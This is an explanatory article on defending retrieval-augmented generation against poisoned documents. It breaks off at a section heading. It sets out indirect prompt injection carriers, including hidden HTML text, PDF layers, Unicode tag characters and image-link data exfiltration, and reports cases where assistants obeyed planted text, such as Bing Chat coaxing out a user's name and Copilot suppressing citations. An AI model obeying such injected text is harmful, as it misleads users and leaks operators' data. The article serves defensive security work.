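# Content security policies for retrieved documents in RAG systems

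## How retrieved text reaches a model, and what a content policy does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a user's question and copies it into the prompt of a large language model, which then writes the answer. Researchers proposed RAG in 2020, and companies use it when answers depend on private or recent information missing from the model's training data, such as internal manuals, product catalogues or this week's web pages. The collection is called the corpus, and each piece of a document that the software selects for the prompt is called a retrieved passage, or chunk.

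Retrieved passages often come from people other than the system's operator, such as suppliers, customers, job applicants and strangers on the web, and any of them can write with an AI reader in mind. A content policy is the set of rules that determine whether a retrieved passage enters the prompt, in what form, and with what label.

Take a company whose purchasing assistant helps staff choose between suppliers of industrial pumps. The assistant retrieves one supplier's product page. Among the specifications, the page contains:

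- (a) a white-on-white sentence telling AI systems to recommend this supplier;
- (b) the same request in visible text, worded as a routine policy note;
- (c) a false claim that a rival has withdrawn its product;
- (d) a genuine instruction asking human buyers to email an order form;
- (e) an image link to an outside server.

A buyer who opens the page in a browser can read everything except (a). Items (a), (b) and (c) are attacks, although (c) contains no instruction. Item (d) is a harmless instruction, and a policy that deletes it leaves the buyer without a way to order. Item (e) may be a photograph of a pump or a way to send data out of the company, and the link alone doesn't show which.

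### From document to prompt

The operator builds the index in advance, and the system searches it each time a user asks a question. Rules can apply at every step.

| Step | What happens | What a rule can do here |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | A crawler or connector fetches documents into the corpus | Refuse a source; record who wrote the document and who can edit it |
| Parsing | A parser turns HTML, PDF or Word files into plain text | Remove text that a human reader would not see; delete scripts and links |
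| Chunking | Software splits the text into passages, often a few hundred words long | Copy the document's source and date onto every passage |
| Indexing | An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores it | Scan the passage once, before any question arrives; store the result and the access rights beside it |
| Retrieval | The system turns the question into numbers in the same way and fetches the closest passages | Exclude documents that this user may not read or this task does not need |
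| Ranking | A second model reorders the candidates by relevance and keeps the best few | Drop or demote suspicious passages |
| Prompt assembly | Software joins the operator's instructions, the passages and the question into one text | Cut out instructions; mark and label what remains |
| Display and action | The application shows the answer or carries out what the model requests | Block links, images and actions that the policy does not allow |

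Parsing removes formatting that human readers rely on. The parser's output has no colours, so the white sentence in (a) looks like any other. Parsing often removes structure too, including the tags that separate a page's comments and metadata from its body. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of this loss using instructions that real websites had aimed at AI systems. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted text in up to 8% of trials when the page was plain text, and smaller models did worst. When the format kept the structural cues, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

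Chunking removes another kind of context. If a passage from the middle of the product page doesn't include the supplier's name, nothing in it shows that the "policy note" in (b) comes from the party it favours. Chunking can also split an instruction across two passages.

Ranking alone offers no protection because it measures relevance, and a page that praises the supplier's pumps is highly relevant to a question about pumps. In corpus poisoning, attackers write documents designed to be retrieved for chosen questions and to make the model give the attacker's answer.

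### One stream of tokens

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens, short strings of characters that the model processes as numbers. After prompt assembly, the operator's instructions, the supplier's page and the buyer's question are all parts of that sequence. Developers put markers between them and train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency that some wordings overcome. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes instructions and data as arriving "in the same stream of tokens", with no reliable mechanism in the model for telling them apart. Databases avoid the equivalent problem by letting programmers send the command and the user's values separately, which a language model's single input doesn't allow.

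*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can exploit retrieved text. It introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack that places instructions for the model in content it will read, rather than in the user's message. The planted text is the injected instruction, and its carrier is the place or format in which it sits, such as visible text, a hidden HTML element or the description attached to an image.

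Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open. Text inside an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, was enough to steer it. In one session, the hidden text gave the assistant little more than the goal of finding out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The assistant made conversation about the user's work, learned that the user was a journalist, obtained a name and offered a link whose address contained a scrambled form of it. Bing Chat also followed some kinds of prompt from a web page that it refused when a user typed them. Instructions in the comments of a code library could influence GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, but the effect shrank considerably inside larger applications. All of these were demonstrations on early 2023 products, without success rates.

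### What a retrieved document can do, and who writes it

Greshake and colleagues sorted the threats into categories used for older cyberattacks, such as fraud, malware and intrusion. For a RAG system, it is more useful to sort them by what happens to the user's question, and there are four possibilities.

A document can make the model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Items (a) and (b) attempt this in a mild form. The potential harm grows with the tools that the model can use. In a mock email assistant that Greshake and colleagues built, an incoming message caused the model to read the user's address book and forward the message to other people.

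A document can also leak data through an image in the model's answer. For example, an injected instruction could get the model to include an image from an outside server and write the company's budget into the image's address. When the answer is displayed, the buyer's device requests the image without anyone clicking on it, and the server's owner can read the budget in the request.

Planting a false answer takes less ingenuity. The assistant is supposed to answer from the passages, so it may repeat (c)'s claim that the rival's pump is off the market. Finally, an attacker can block an answer altogether. Google's security researchers found a website with hidden text meant to lure AI systems to a second page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their resources or make them time out.

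The attacker can be anyone who can get text into the corpus. That person controls a document's wording, formatting and timing, but not the operator's instructions, the model or the question, although questions are easy to guess when the document is a product page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, assume roughly this kind of attacker, a job applicant who fully controls a PDF and is generally aware that employers screen by machine, but has no access to the screening system. Some attackers know more. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub and found 43 attacks in bug reports, proposed code changes and similar posts. One in five named the real tools or output fields of the AI agent it targeted, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration first. An adaptive attacker also probes the defence and changes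 the attack to suit it.

The attacker also doesn't need to break into anything. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in a public web crawl, 80.6% came from the site's own operator, 17.6% from third parties publishing on the site, for instance in job adverts, and 1.8% from user comments. The supplier in the example owns the page, so the purchasing assistant can infer very little from the page's authenticity.

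### The browser's Content Security Policy

Content policies have a precedent on the web in Content Security Policy (CSP), a standard that protects sites against cross-site scripting, in which someone injects a script into a page that visitors trust. With each page, the site's owner sends a list of approved origins for each type of content, such as scripts or images. The browser refuses to load a script or image from an origin that isn't on the list, and it ignores scripts written directly into the page unless the owner has expressly allowed them. It can also report each violation to an address the owner chooses. A report-only mode sends these reports without blocking anything, so the owner can test a policy before relying on it.

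Much of this carries over to RAG wherever ordinary code enforces the policy. The retriever can reject any document whose source is not on an approved list. The program that displays the answer can block images from unlisted servers, which prevents (e) regardless of what the model wrote. An operator can run a new rule in report-only mode for a few weeks and count what it would have blocked.

The comparison does not hold for the model. A browser recognises a script by its syntax, and the browser's own code decides whether the script runs. An injected instruction has no syntax of its own, because (b) and (d) are both ordinary English sentences that ask for something. If the operator labels the page as untrusted supplier text, the label becomes a few more tokens in the prompt. It may make the model less likely to follow (b), but it does not bind the model as the approved list binds a browser.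 The comparison also fails on authorship, because a site's owner writes a browser policy for the owner's own pages, while a RAG operator writes rules for documents by other people, some of whom want the rules to fail.

### Filtering, sanitising and labelling

Filtering keeps a passage or drops it whole. The choice may depend on the passage's source or on a detector, a component that scores passages for signs of attack. A sanitiser removes or rewrites parts of a passage and lets the rest through. Labelling leaves the text unchanged and attaches a trust label, a machine-readable mark of where the text came from and how far the system may rely on it. Filtering out the supplier's page would remove the order instruction and the pump specifications along with the attacks. A sanitiser could remove (a) and leave (d). A label would leave all five items and record that a supplier wrote them.

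Two rates measure how well such rules work.

- Attack success rate (ASR) = attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all attempts
- False-positive rate (FPR) = harmless passages that the detector flags ÷ all harmless passages

An ASR varies widely with the model, attack and task. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no attack worked on any model once software had stripped out the HTML comments. Search Engine Journal reports an experiment in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 research papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them. Instructions to write a favourable review succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. Part of the gap probably comes from the task, since leaning towards praise is much closer to reviewing a paper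 than copying out a secret access token is to sorting bug reports. The supplier's request for a recommendation looks more like the request for a favourable review.

An FPR means little without some idea of how rare attacks are. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose detectors over 10,000 resumes, of which 100 contained hidden text meant to sway the screening. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of the resumes it flagged contained an attack, which implies that it also flagged more than nine in ten of the harmless ones. PromptArmor raised only about five false alarms among the 9,900 harmless resumes, an FPR of roughly 0.05%, but it missed 93 of the 100 attacks. Where attacks are rarer, even a detector with a respectable FPR can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million GitHub items, so a detector with an FPR of 1%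 would produce some 33,000 false alarms for each real attack.

### Injected instructions in real documents

People do plant such text, though the best-known figures need some care.

The most quoted study of prompt injection on the web comes from Google, which searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion web pages in each snapshot. The researchers looked for known injection phrases, had the Gemini model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute count, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Much of what the researchers found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and notices to keep AI systems away. Attempts at data theft were few and crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in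 the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint, which found a more pointed example, a page containing a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step directions for AI agents that can make payments.

Among 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or a product, as the supplier's does, and 13 were meant to extract data. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system's output, mostly by making it produce garbage. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not render.

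Hidden text is far more common in resumes, where applicants have a direct interest in how the software rates them. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, which is 1.19% of one dataset and 0.91% of the other. Their manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven was a false alarm. More than 90% of the flagged resumes contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, and no instructions, so Search Engine Journal's heading "1% Of Resumes Now Carry Hidden Instructions" overstates the result, as the article's own text makes clear. Based on the study's percentages, roughly 140 resumes in the whole collection contained instructions to the screening system. Hidden keywords also predate the models; applicants were using them against conventional search software in 2019. In the longer-running dataset, the share of flagged resumes rose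 to about 1.2% in 2024 and had fallen to 0.67% by the second half of 2025.

Microsoft (2026) is the source of the often-repeated figure of 31 companies. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, and ready-made website plugins had made the prompts easier to deploy. This is good evidence of motive, since it shows ordinary firms doing what the pump supplier does, but poor evidence about retrieved documents. The prompts were in "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open an assistant with the text already filled in as though the user had typed it, so a content policy for retrieved passages would not apply to them.

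Text that addresses an AI system is often harmless. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, code proposals and comments and confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text meant for AI agents. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks. The same words can be configuration or sabotage, depending on whether the project or an outsider wrote them, so they define an attack as text meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests.

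These surveys would all have missed a visible request in the tone of a policy note, like (b), and the false claim in (c). Google and Khodayari et al. started from lists of known phrases, Zhang et al. and Nakibly and Babo looked for concealed text, and Microsoft looked at links. The published counts therefore don't measure how common either (b) or (c) is.

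## Rules on who can write a document and who may read it

A source rule accepts or rejects a document based on where it came from, before any software examines the text. The simplest is an allowlist, which limits the system to retrieving documents from approved sources. The purchasing assistant's list might contain the company's purchasing manual, a trade database and the websites of forty vetted suppliers. If a pump maker isn't on the list, what it writes about itself won't affect the assistant.

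The rule doesn't distinguish between the five items on the supplier's page. If the supplier is on the list, all of them can enter the prompt, and if it isn't, all of them stay out, including the ordering instruction in (d). Approving a whole domain can also admit text the operator didn't intend to allow, such as its comment section. Third parties and commenters planted some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, so it is safer to list only the part of the site that the supplier's own staff can edit.

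An allowlist may not block unlisted sources. *RAG Pipeline*, the guide to the R security package llmshieldr, describes a list of trusted sources that only affects a passage's risk score. A passage from an unlisted source gets a medium-severity warning, and warnings about sources and statistical anomalies can together add no more than 0.3 to the score. In the guide's example, the software drops a passage from an unknown source, but that passage also contains blatant attack phrases. A polite request like (b) from the same source might get through.

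### Who can write to the corpus

An attacker can get around an allowlist of sources by writing to one of the sources on it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* warns that anyone who has ever had write access to a source may be able to communicate directly with the model. Its example is an application that answers questions about people's favourite books, using entries from a web form. Someone enters an instruction instead of a title, and the application then names the book that person chose when users ask about anyone else's favourite.

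NVIDIA recommends least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires, and applies it to the format of an entry as well as to its author. If suppliers enter delivery times in a field that accepts only a number of days, they cannot add a "policy note" as they could in a free-text field. The word "ever" in the warning matters because text stays in the index after its author loses permission to write. For example, closing a former employee's account does not remove that person's wiki pages from the index.

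*DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports among the private sources that an operator may not fully control. It also cites earlier experiments in which one poisoned document was enough to produce a wrong answer the attacker chose.

### Review before indexing

An operator can hold new documents back until a person or a program has checked them, but this delays their appearance in searches. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* by feeding documents into a live database while the checking program fell behind. Without any check, searches returned planted passages a median of 49 times. The median was 34 when documents were searchable while they waited for the check, and 7 when the system also withdrew any document still unchecked after one second. Holding every document back until it was checked reduced the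 median to zero, but harmless documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear, compared with 0.62 seconds when the checker kept up.

Those counts assume a checker that never makes mistakes. The researchers also tested a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents written with the method it was calibrated on, but only 4 of 64 written with another method. It also rejected 65 of 320 harmless documents.

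For pump specifications, a few seconds' delay doesn't matter, and even a day's wait for a human reviewer is probably acceptable. The reviewer should read the parser's output, because the white sentence in (a) is invisible in a browser. A supplier can edit a page after approval, so the system should either keep using the approved copy or send the page back for review when it changes.

### What a signature proves

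A provenance record describes where a document came from and what has happened to it since. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists metadata, authorship, hashes, digital signatures and certificates among the things investigators can check. In a RAG system, a useful record contains the author or account, the source, the time of retrieval, the version, a hash and the result of any signature check. The ingestion software copies this record onto every passage, and later code can also use it as a trust label.

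A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so comparing hashes reveals an edit but not the author. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate or other trustworthy record must link the key to the supplier. The signature doesn't prove that the text is true or harmless, or that nobody has stolen the key. If the pump supplier signs its page, the signature is equally valid for the specifications, the hidden sentence and the false claim about the rival.

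In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) states as a formal proposition about government RAG systems that, against an insider with a valid signing key, a defence that checks only signatures has the same attack success rate as no defence. In the proof, the insider changes a number in a document and signs the new version, and the system verifies the signature and admits the document. Signatures remain useful against outsiders who submit unsigned or forged documents.

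The check has to happen before the software derives anything else from the document. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a list of approved hashes in LightRAG, a system that stores passages alongside a graph of the people, things and relationships they mention. The list kept all passages from unapproved documents out of the prompt. But LightRAG had already used those documents to write short descriptions for its graph, and every attack that still worked came through those descriptions. When the researchers added an unregistered amendment to the regulations, its wording reached the prompt this way in 14 of 16 measurable cases. A hash list also can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, and people who consult building regulations need new amendments most.

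Provenance records also help an operator decide what to withdraw after an attack. Xu and colleagues tested withdrawal by source, by batch and by individual item, and all three removed all the poison. The collateral removal of clean content was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. Withdrawing single items is safe only if the operator knows exactly which ones are bad. After someone has stolen a supplier's password, the operator may have to withdraw everything from that source.

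### Filtering by the reader's permissions

Permission-aware retrieval removes passages that the current user may not read. The buyer in the example may read product pages and the purchasing manual, but not the finance department's contract files. The system stores each document's access rights with its passages and compares them with the user's identity.

Suppose the buyer asks what the company usually pays for pumps, and the assistant uses the ten closest passages. Eight of them come from the contract files, which the buyer may not read. If the system removes those eight after the search, the assistant has only two passages to answer from, even if dozens of permitted ones ranked eleventh or lower. Searching only the permitted passages from the start would give it ten.

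Fetching extra candidates can make up the shortfall. If the system needs *k* passages and fetches α times as many, it will fall short if more than 1 − 1/α of them are forbidden. Fetching four times as many works up to a forbidden share of 75%. In the buyer's case the share is 80%, so 40 candidates leave 8 permitted passages, and the system must fetch 50 to get the 10 it needs.

The average share of forbidden documents can mislead, because these documents tend to concentrate on particular subjects, such as prices or salaries. Xu and colleagues measured how often searches fell short when documents were hidden because nobody had checked them yet. With 30% of the collection hidden and twice the needed number of candidates fetched, searches returned too few documents 0.7% of the time when the hidden documents were scattered at random, 8% when they were clustered by meaning, and 26% when the researchers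 deliberately placed them around the test questions. Fetching four times as many candidates eliminated the shortfall in all three cases.

The wider search takes more computing time. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate that the number of candidates a shared index must examine is inversely proportional to the share of passages the user's role may read. A role that may read a fifth of the collection therefore needs a search about five times as wide. A separate index for each role avoids this, but duplicates every document that several roles share. Han and colleagues find a shared index more efficient for roles that can read most of the collection, and separate indexes better for roles that can read little of it.

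| Method | Passages returned in the buyer's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | 2, unless the system fetches extra | The database has already released the forbidden passages |
| Filter within the search, using access rights stored with each passage | 10 | A permission change has to reach every passage of the document |
| Separate index for each group | 10 | Shared documents take up space in several indexes |

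Filtering passages after retrieval is the least secure option because a single failed check lets a forbidden passage into the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "Insufficient alone". *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, reaches a similar conclusion and cites two studies in which access rules inside the database engine eliminated leaks between customers sharing a system.

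A check against a live list after the search still has one advantage, which is that it can apply a change in access immediately. When Xu and colleagues hid a document through the index of the Milvus database, searches under its two looser consistency settings kept returning it for roughly 0.3 seconds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore uses both the index and a later check in its worked example, with a separate index for the most restricted documents.

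Permission filtering does little to stop planted instructions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker can put them in a low-classification document that everyone may read. Every buyer may read the supplier's page, so all five items pass the filter. The filter does limit what (e) could leak, since passages that the buyer is not allowed to read never enter the prompt.

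### Stale permissions and the ConfusedPilot study

A RAG index holds copies of the documents and often of their permissions. If someone deletes a file or withdraws a colleague's access, the assistant can keep using the old copy until the system updates the index.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem on Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that searches a company's files. The attacker was an employee with no special privileges who saved a false sales report to a shared drive. The false report alone had little effect, because Copilot presented it next to the genuine one and linked to both. When the attacker added a sentence to the false report saying that it took priority over other documents, Copilot used only that report. Further sentences made Copilot omit the citation or refuse to answer.

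After the researchers deleted the false report, Copilot continued to use it in text answers for about 42 seconds. The longest delay, about 183 seconds, came after they removed genuine information from a file but kept the file itself. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that accidentally sharing a confidential file could cause a leak in the same way, even if the owner corrects the mistake before anyone opens the file, because the indexer may already have copied it. However, they timed only deletions, not withdrawn permissions.

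False content can also remain after the original document is deleted from the index. If a manager saves Copilot's answer as a new report, the false figures are now in a second document, with the manager's name on it. Restoring the database from a backup can also bring back withdrawn items, so Xu and colleagues advise operators to keep a record of those items for as long as any backup contains them.

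The timings are from 2024 and may not describe Copilot today, but the cause remains in any system that updates its index periodically. The project page for *ConfusedPilot* reports the same problem in RAG systems built on other models, without measurements, and attributes it to poor access control. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, claims that the problem affects all major RAG implementations, but the article comes from Symmetry Systems, a security vendor whose chief executive supervised the research. Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the attack.

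A more recent Copilot fault had a different cause, a coding error, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. In early 2026, the error let the assistant summarise messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders that companies had labelled confidential and excluded from its reach. Microsoft deployed a fix and said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. An operator can look for this kind of gap by placing a labelled test document in each folder and asking the assistant about it.

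### When "internal" doesn't mean trusted

Many source rules treat internal documents as safe. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing email that would have exploited such a rule. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the message as coming from a public-sector domain, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient and a trusted spam score. These features helped it pass reputation-based filters. It contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent.

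Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino doesn't say whether the attackers forged the address or controlled the mailbox. The difference matters for the defence because checking the email's signature can expose a forged sender, but a message from a captured mailbox carries a genuine signature. In *Your email knows where your money is*, Chadha reports on a simulation in which Barracuda's testers used a captured employee account to send a phishing link to the chief executive, who clicked on it. The testers eventually redirected a payment of $247,500. Although this was a vendor's staged test, it shows how much people can trust a real internal address.

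Outsiders can often write to internal systems without capturing anything. TechTarget's *News brief* describes spam that attackers sent through the genuine customer-support accounts of companies such as Live Nation and Tinder, and an attack on Google's Gemini assistant through the description field of a calendar invitation. The purchasing assistant has similar openings:

| Source inside the company | Who can write to it |
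|---|---|
| Supplier tickets | Any supplier that can open a ticket |
| Product reviews | Customers, and anyone posing as one |
| Shared project drive | Employees and every outside partner with edit rights |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation |

Classifying text by the least trusted person who can edit it works better than classifying it by storage location, which would mark all four as internal. Where the system allows it, the rule should apply to each field separately. In a supplier ticket, the supplier writes the description and an employee writes the resolution, so the two fields need different provenance records even though they share a page.

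## Removing hidden text and active formatting

A sanitiser tries to delete whatever a parser would extract but a buyer would not see in a browser. It also disables links and images that could carry data out of the company. On the supplier's page, it should remove the white sentence in (a) and the image link in (e). It does not remove the visible request in (b), the false claim in (c) or the ordering instruction in (d).

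### How the two versions come to differ

HTML has the most places to hide text, including comments and metadata meant for search engines. CSS style rules can also switch an element off, shrink it to a single pixel, push it off the screen or cover it. Images have alt text, which describes the picture to people who can't see it, and ARIA attributes describe buttons and other parts of the page to screen readers. Keeping these descriptions is useful, but a parser that does so also keeps whatever an attacker writes in them.

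Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends ahead of the page. A parser that stores only the body of the page drops these without losing any page content. Another 1,996 were in structured data, mostly blocks of facts that sites publish for search engines. Removing this data may lose useful information, such as the price and model number on a product page. Of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, 2,703 were hidden by styling, only 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers reloaded the pages. The most common hiding method was (a), text in nearly the same colour as its background.

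A PDF is a set of drawing instructions, and the text that software extracts from it may not match what appears on the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists several ways the two can differ: white or tiny letters, text beyond the edge of the page, switched-off layers, an invisible text mode, and fonts that draw a different letter from the one stored in the file. Extraction tools handle some of these differently. The widely used pdftotext ignores switched-off layers and text outside the outer page boundary, but Murray found that ChatGPT could read both. An operator who checks the output of one tool but feeds the model from another may therefore check text that differs from what the model receives.

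Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters that can hide content even in plain text. Zero-width characters take up no space and mostly control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. Tag characters were originally meant to mark the language of a text, according to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) hid entire messages by encoding each letter either as eight zero-width characters representing ones and zeros or as a matching tag character. Tokenisers keep tag characters as distinct tokens, so the hidden message reaches the model. Look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a", are visible but can defeat a filter that searches for exact words.

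Howard (2026) describes a small experiment with a hidden text layer in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. He gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for a complete answer sheet. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer also contained a sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation, and odder requests, such as asking the assistant to identify its provider and version. Both assistants solved the sixth question in that version, and neither added a question when given the clean version.

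Both noticed the discrepancy. Claude said the question was missing from the printed page and that it had included the question for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, but still solved the question. Neither complied with the odder requests. One run per assistant and version is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results suggest that a hidden request can succeed when it resembles the user's task. Item (a) does resemble it, since the buyer asked for a recommendation. Deleting the sentence before the model reads it avoids relying on the model's judgement.

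### A sanitiser, step by step

For a web page, a typical sanitiser works in this order:

1. **Parse the page.** Load it in a browser engine that runs without a screen, so that the style rules apply. The white colour in (a) may come from a separate style file, and a search of the sentence's own markup would miss it.
2. **Drop hidden elements, including their text.** This covers comments, metadata, scripts, and any element that is switched off, tiny, off-screen, covered or the same colour as its background.
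3. **Keep only allowed tags.** The list might include headings, paragraphs, lists and tables. Everything else goes, including attributes. An allowlist also handles carriers that nobody anticipated, such as the made-up HTML tags in which Khodayari and colleagues found injections.
4. **Normalise the characters.** The usual choice is a standard procedure called NFKC, which replaces many variant characters with a common form.
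5. **Remove control characters.** These include zero-width characters, tag characters and the marks that reverse the direction of text.
6. **Neutralise links and images.** Keep the words of a link and drop its address, unless the address is on an approved list. Replace an image with a neutral placeholder.

Step 2 needs thresholds, and a threshold that suits a survey may be too aggressive for deletion. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as concealed if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. Web accessibility guidelines set the same minimum for ordinary text, but plenty of pale grey small print is readable below it. A sanitiser that deleted everything below 4.5 to 1 would remove delivery terms that a buyer can see.

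Step 3 does not specify what happens to the text inside a forbidden tag. Deleting it is safer, but many sites wrap ordinary paragraphs in unusual tags, so deleting too much can empty a page. If the text is visible, keeping it as plain text is usually better.

Step 6 can damage (d). If the page shows the words "email us" and the address appears only in the link, the buyer won't know where to send the form once the link is removed. The sanitiser should therefore write the address out as text. It also has to look for Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. An HTML parser treats Markdown as ordinary text, but many chat interfaces convert it into live links and images.

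Removing (e) from the passage stops the model from copying that link into its answer, but an injected instruction can still make the model build a new one. So the display program still has to block external images, which EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used to steal data.

A sanitiser should also record what it removes. *ResumeShield* (2026), a design for screening job applications, leaves a marker wherever its pattern filter removes something, so that a reviewer can see the cut. A log of deleted hidden text also lets reviewers see what was removed. A supplier whose pages repeatedly contain white text addressed to AI systems may not belong on the approved list.

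### What NFKC does and does not change

Unicode often gives several codes to characters that readers treat as the same. NFKC normalization merges many of these codes, which helps search and filtering, but it can change the meaning of technical text.

| On the page | After NFKC | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "ﬂow" with a joined "fl" | flow | Easier to search |
| ＰＵＭＰ in full-width letters | PUMP | Easier to search and filter |
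| 10⁵ Pa | 105 Pa | Pressure is wrong by a factor of almost a thousand |
| 2½ inch | 21⁄2 inch | Easy to misread as 21 halves |
| Cyrillic "а" in a Latin word | Unchanged | A word filter can still miss it |
| Zero-width and tag characters | Unchanged | Step 5 has to remove them |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because this can erase meaningful distinctions. For pump specifications, the sanitiser could first rewrite superscripts and fractions in an unambiguous form, such as 10^5 and 2 1/2. Alternatively, it could normalise a copy for searching and scanning, and give the model the text in NFC, a milder form that preserves superscripts and fractions. The model would then also receive any tricks that NFKC would have undone, so this is only sensible if the system acts on what the scan finds.

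Look-alike letters need a separate table. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) maps each character to a representative of its group of look-alikes, and two strings are confusable if they produce the same result, called a skeleton. Skeletons are for comparison, not display, because the digit 1 becomes a lower-case "l" and the model number A11 would turn into "All". The blogger paultendo makes the same point in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* about the table, which covers about 6,565 characters and conflicts with NFKC on 31 of them. It is safer to flag words that mix alphabets, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter, and leave the text as it is.

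### Comparing with the rendered page, or rebuilding it

Unlike the sanitiser described above, Murray's PhantomLint does not need a rule for every hiding method, because it compares the extracted text with what is visible on the rendered page. It looks for blocks of extracted text that resemble instructions to an AI system, renders the part of the page where each block should appear, and reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR). If words in the extracted text are missing from the OCR result, the tool reports them as hidden.

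PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 26 of Murray's test documents, which covered nine hiding methods, and in 113 real documents. The second result is partly circular, because Murray found many of those documents by searching for well-known attack phrases, some of which are also in the tool's default list. A polite request in different words might never reach the OCR stage. On 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, the tool raised three alarms, all false. Two came from OCR errors on non-English letters and one from deliberately small print. It took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, which is acceptable for indexing a document once but far too slow while a user waits.

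The comparison has to happen before the software discards the original file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text can lose the positions, colours and drawing modes that show a sentence was hidden. They generated 29,322 PDFs, pairing attack files with harmless files made from the same base document so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the template. Detectors that used only the file's structure did poorly on these pairs. One that combined structure with the extracted text classified 95.9% of a balanced test set correctly, although the researchers caution that this doesn't establish robustness on real documents.

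An operator could also leave the structure in and let the model work out what was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues measured lower attack rates for structured formats, which seems to support this, but some of the improvement came from failed trials. About 20% of trials with HTML and 26% with the raw server response ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The error rate for plain text was 0.7%. A snapshot of the rendered page that kept its structure was more promising, with the same 1.1% attack rate as HTML and a 3.5% error rate.

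The strictest alternative is to rebuild the document. Email security products have long done this with attachments by extracting the information, discarding the original file and creating a new one. A RAG operator could define a form for supplier pages with fields for model number, flow rate, pressure, price and ordering address, and index only the completed form. This doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Items (a), (b), (c) and (e) are dropped because the form has no field for them, but (d) remains because the form includes an ordering address. An attack can also get through in any field that accepts free text, such as a product description. If a language model fills in the form, it reads the whole page and may follow an injected instruction.

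### OpenRAG-Soc and its reconstruction

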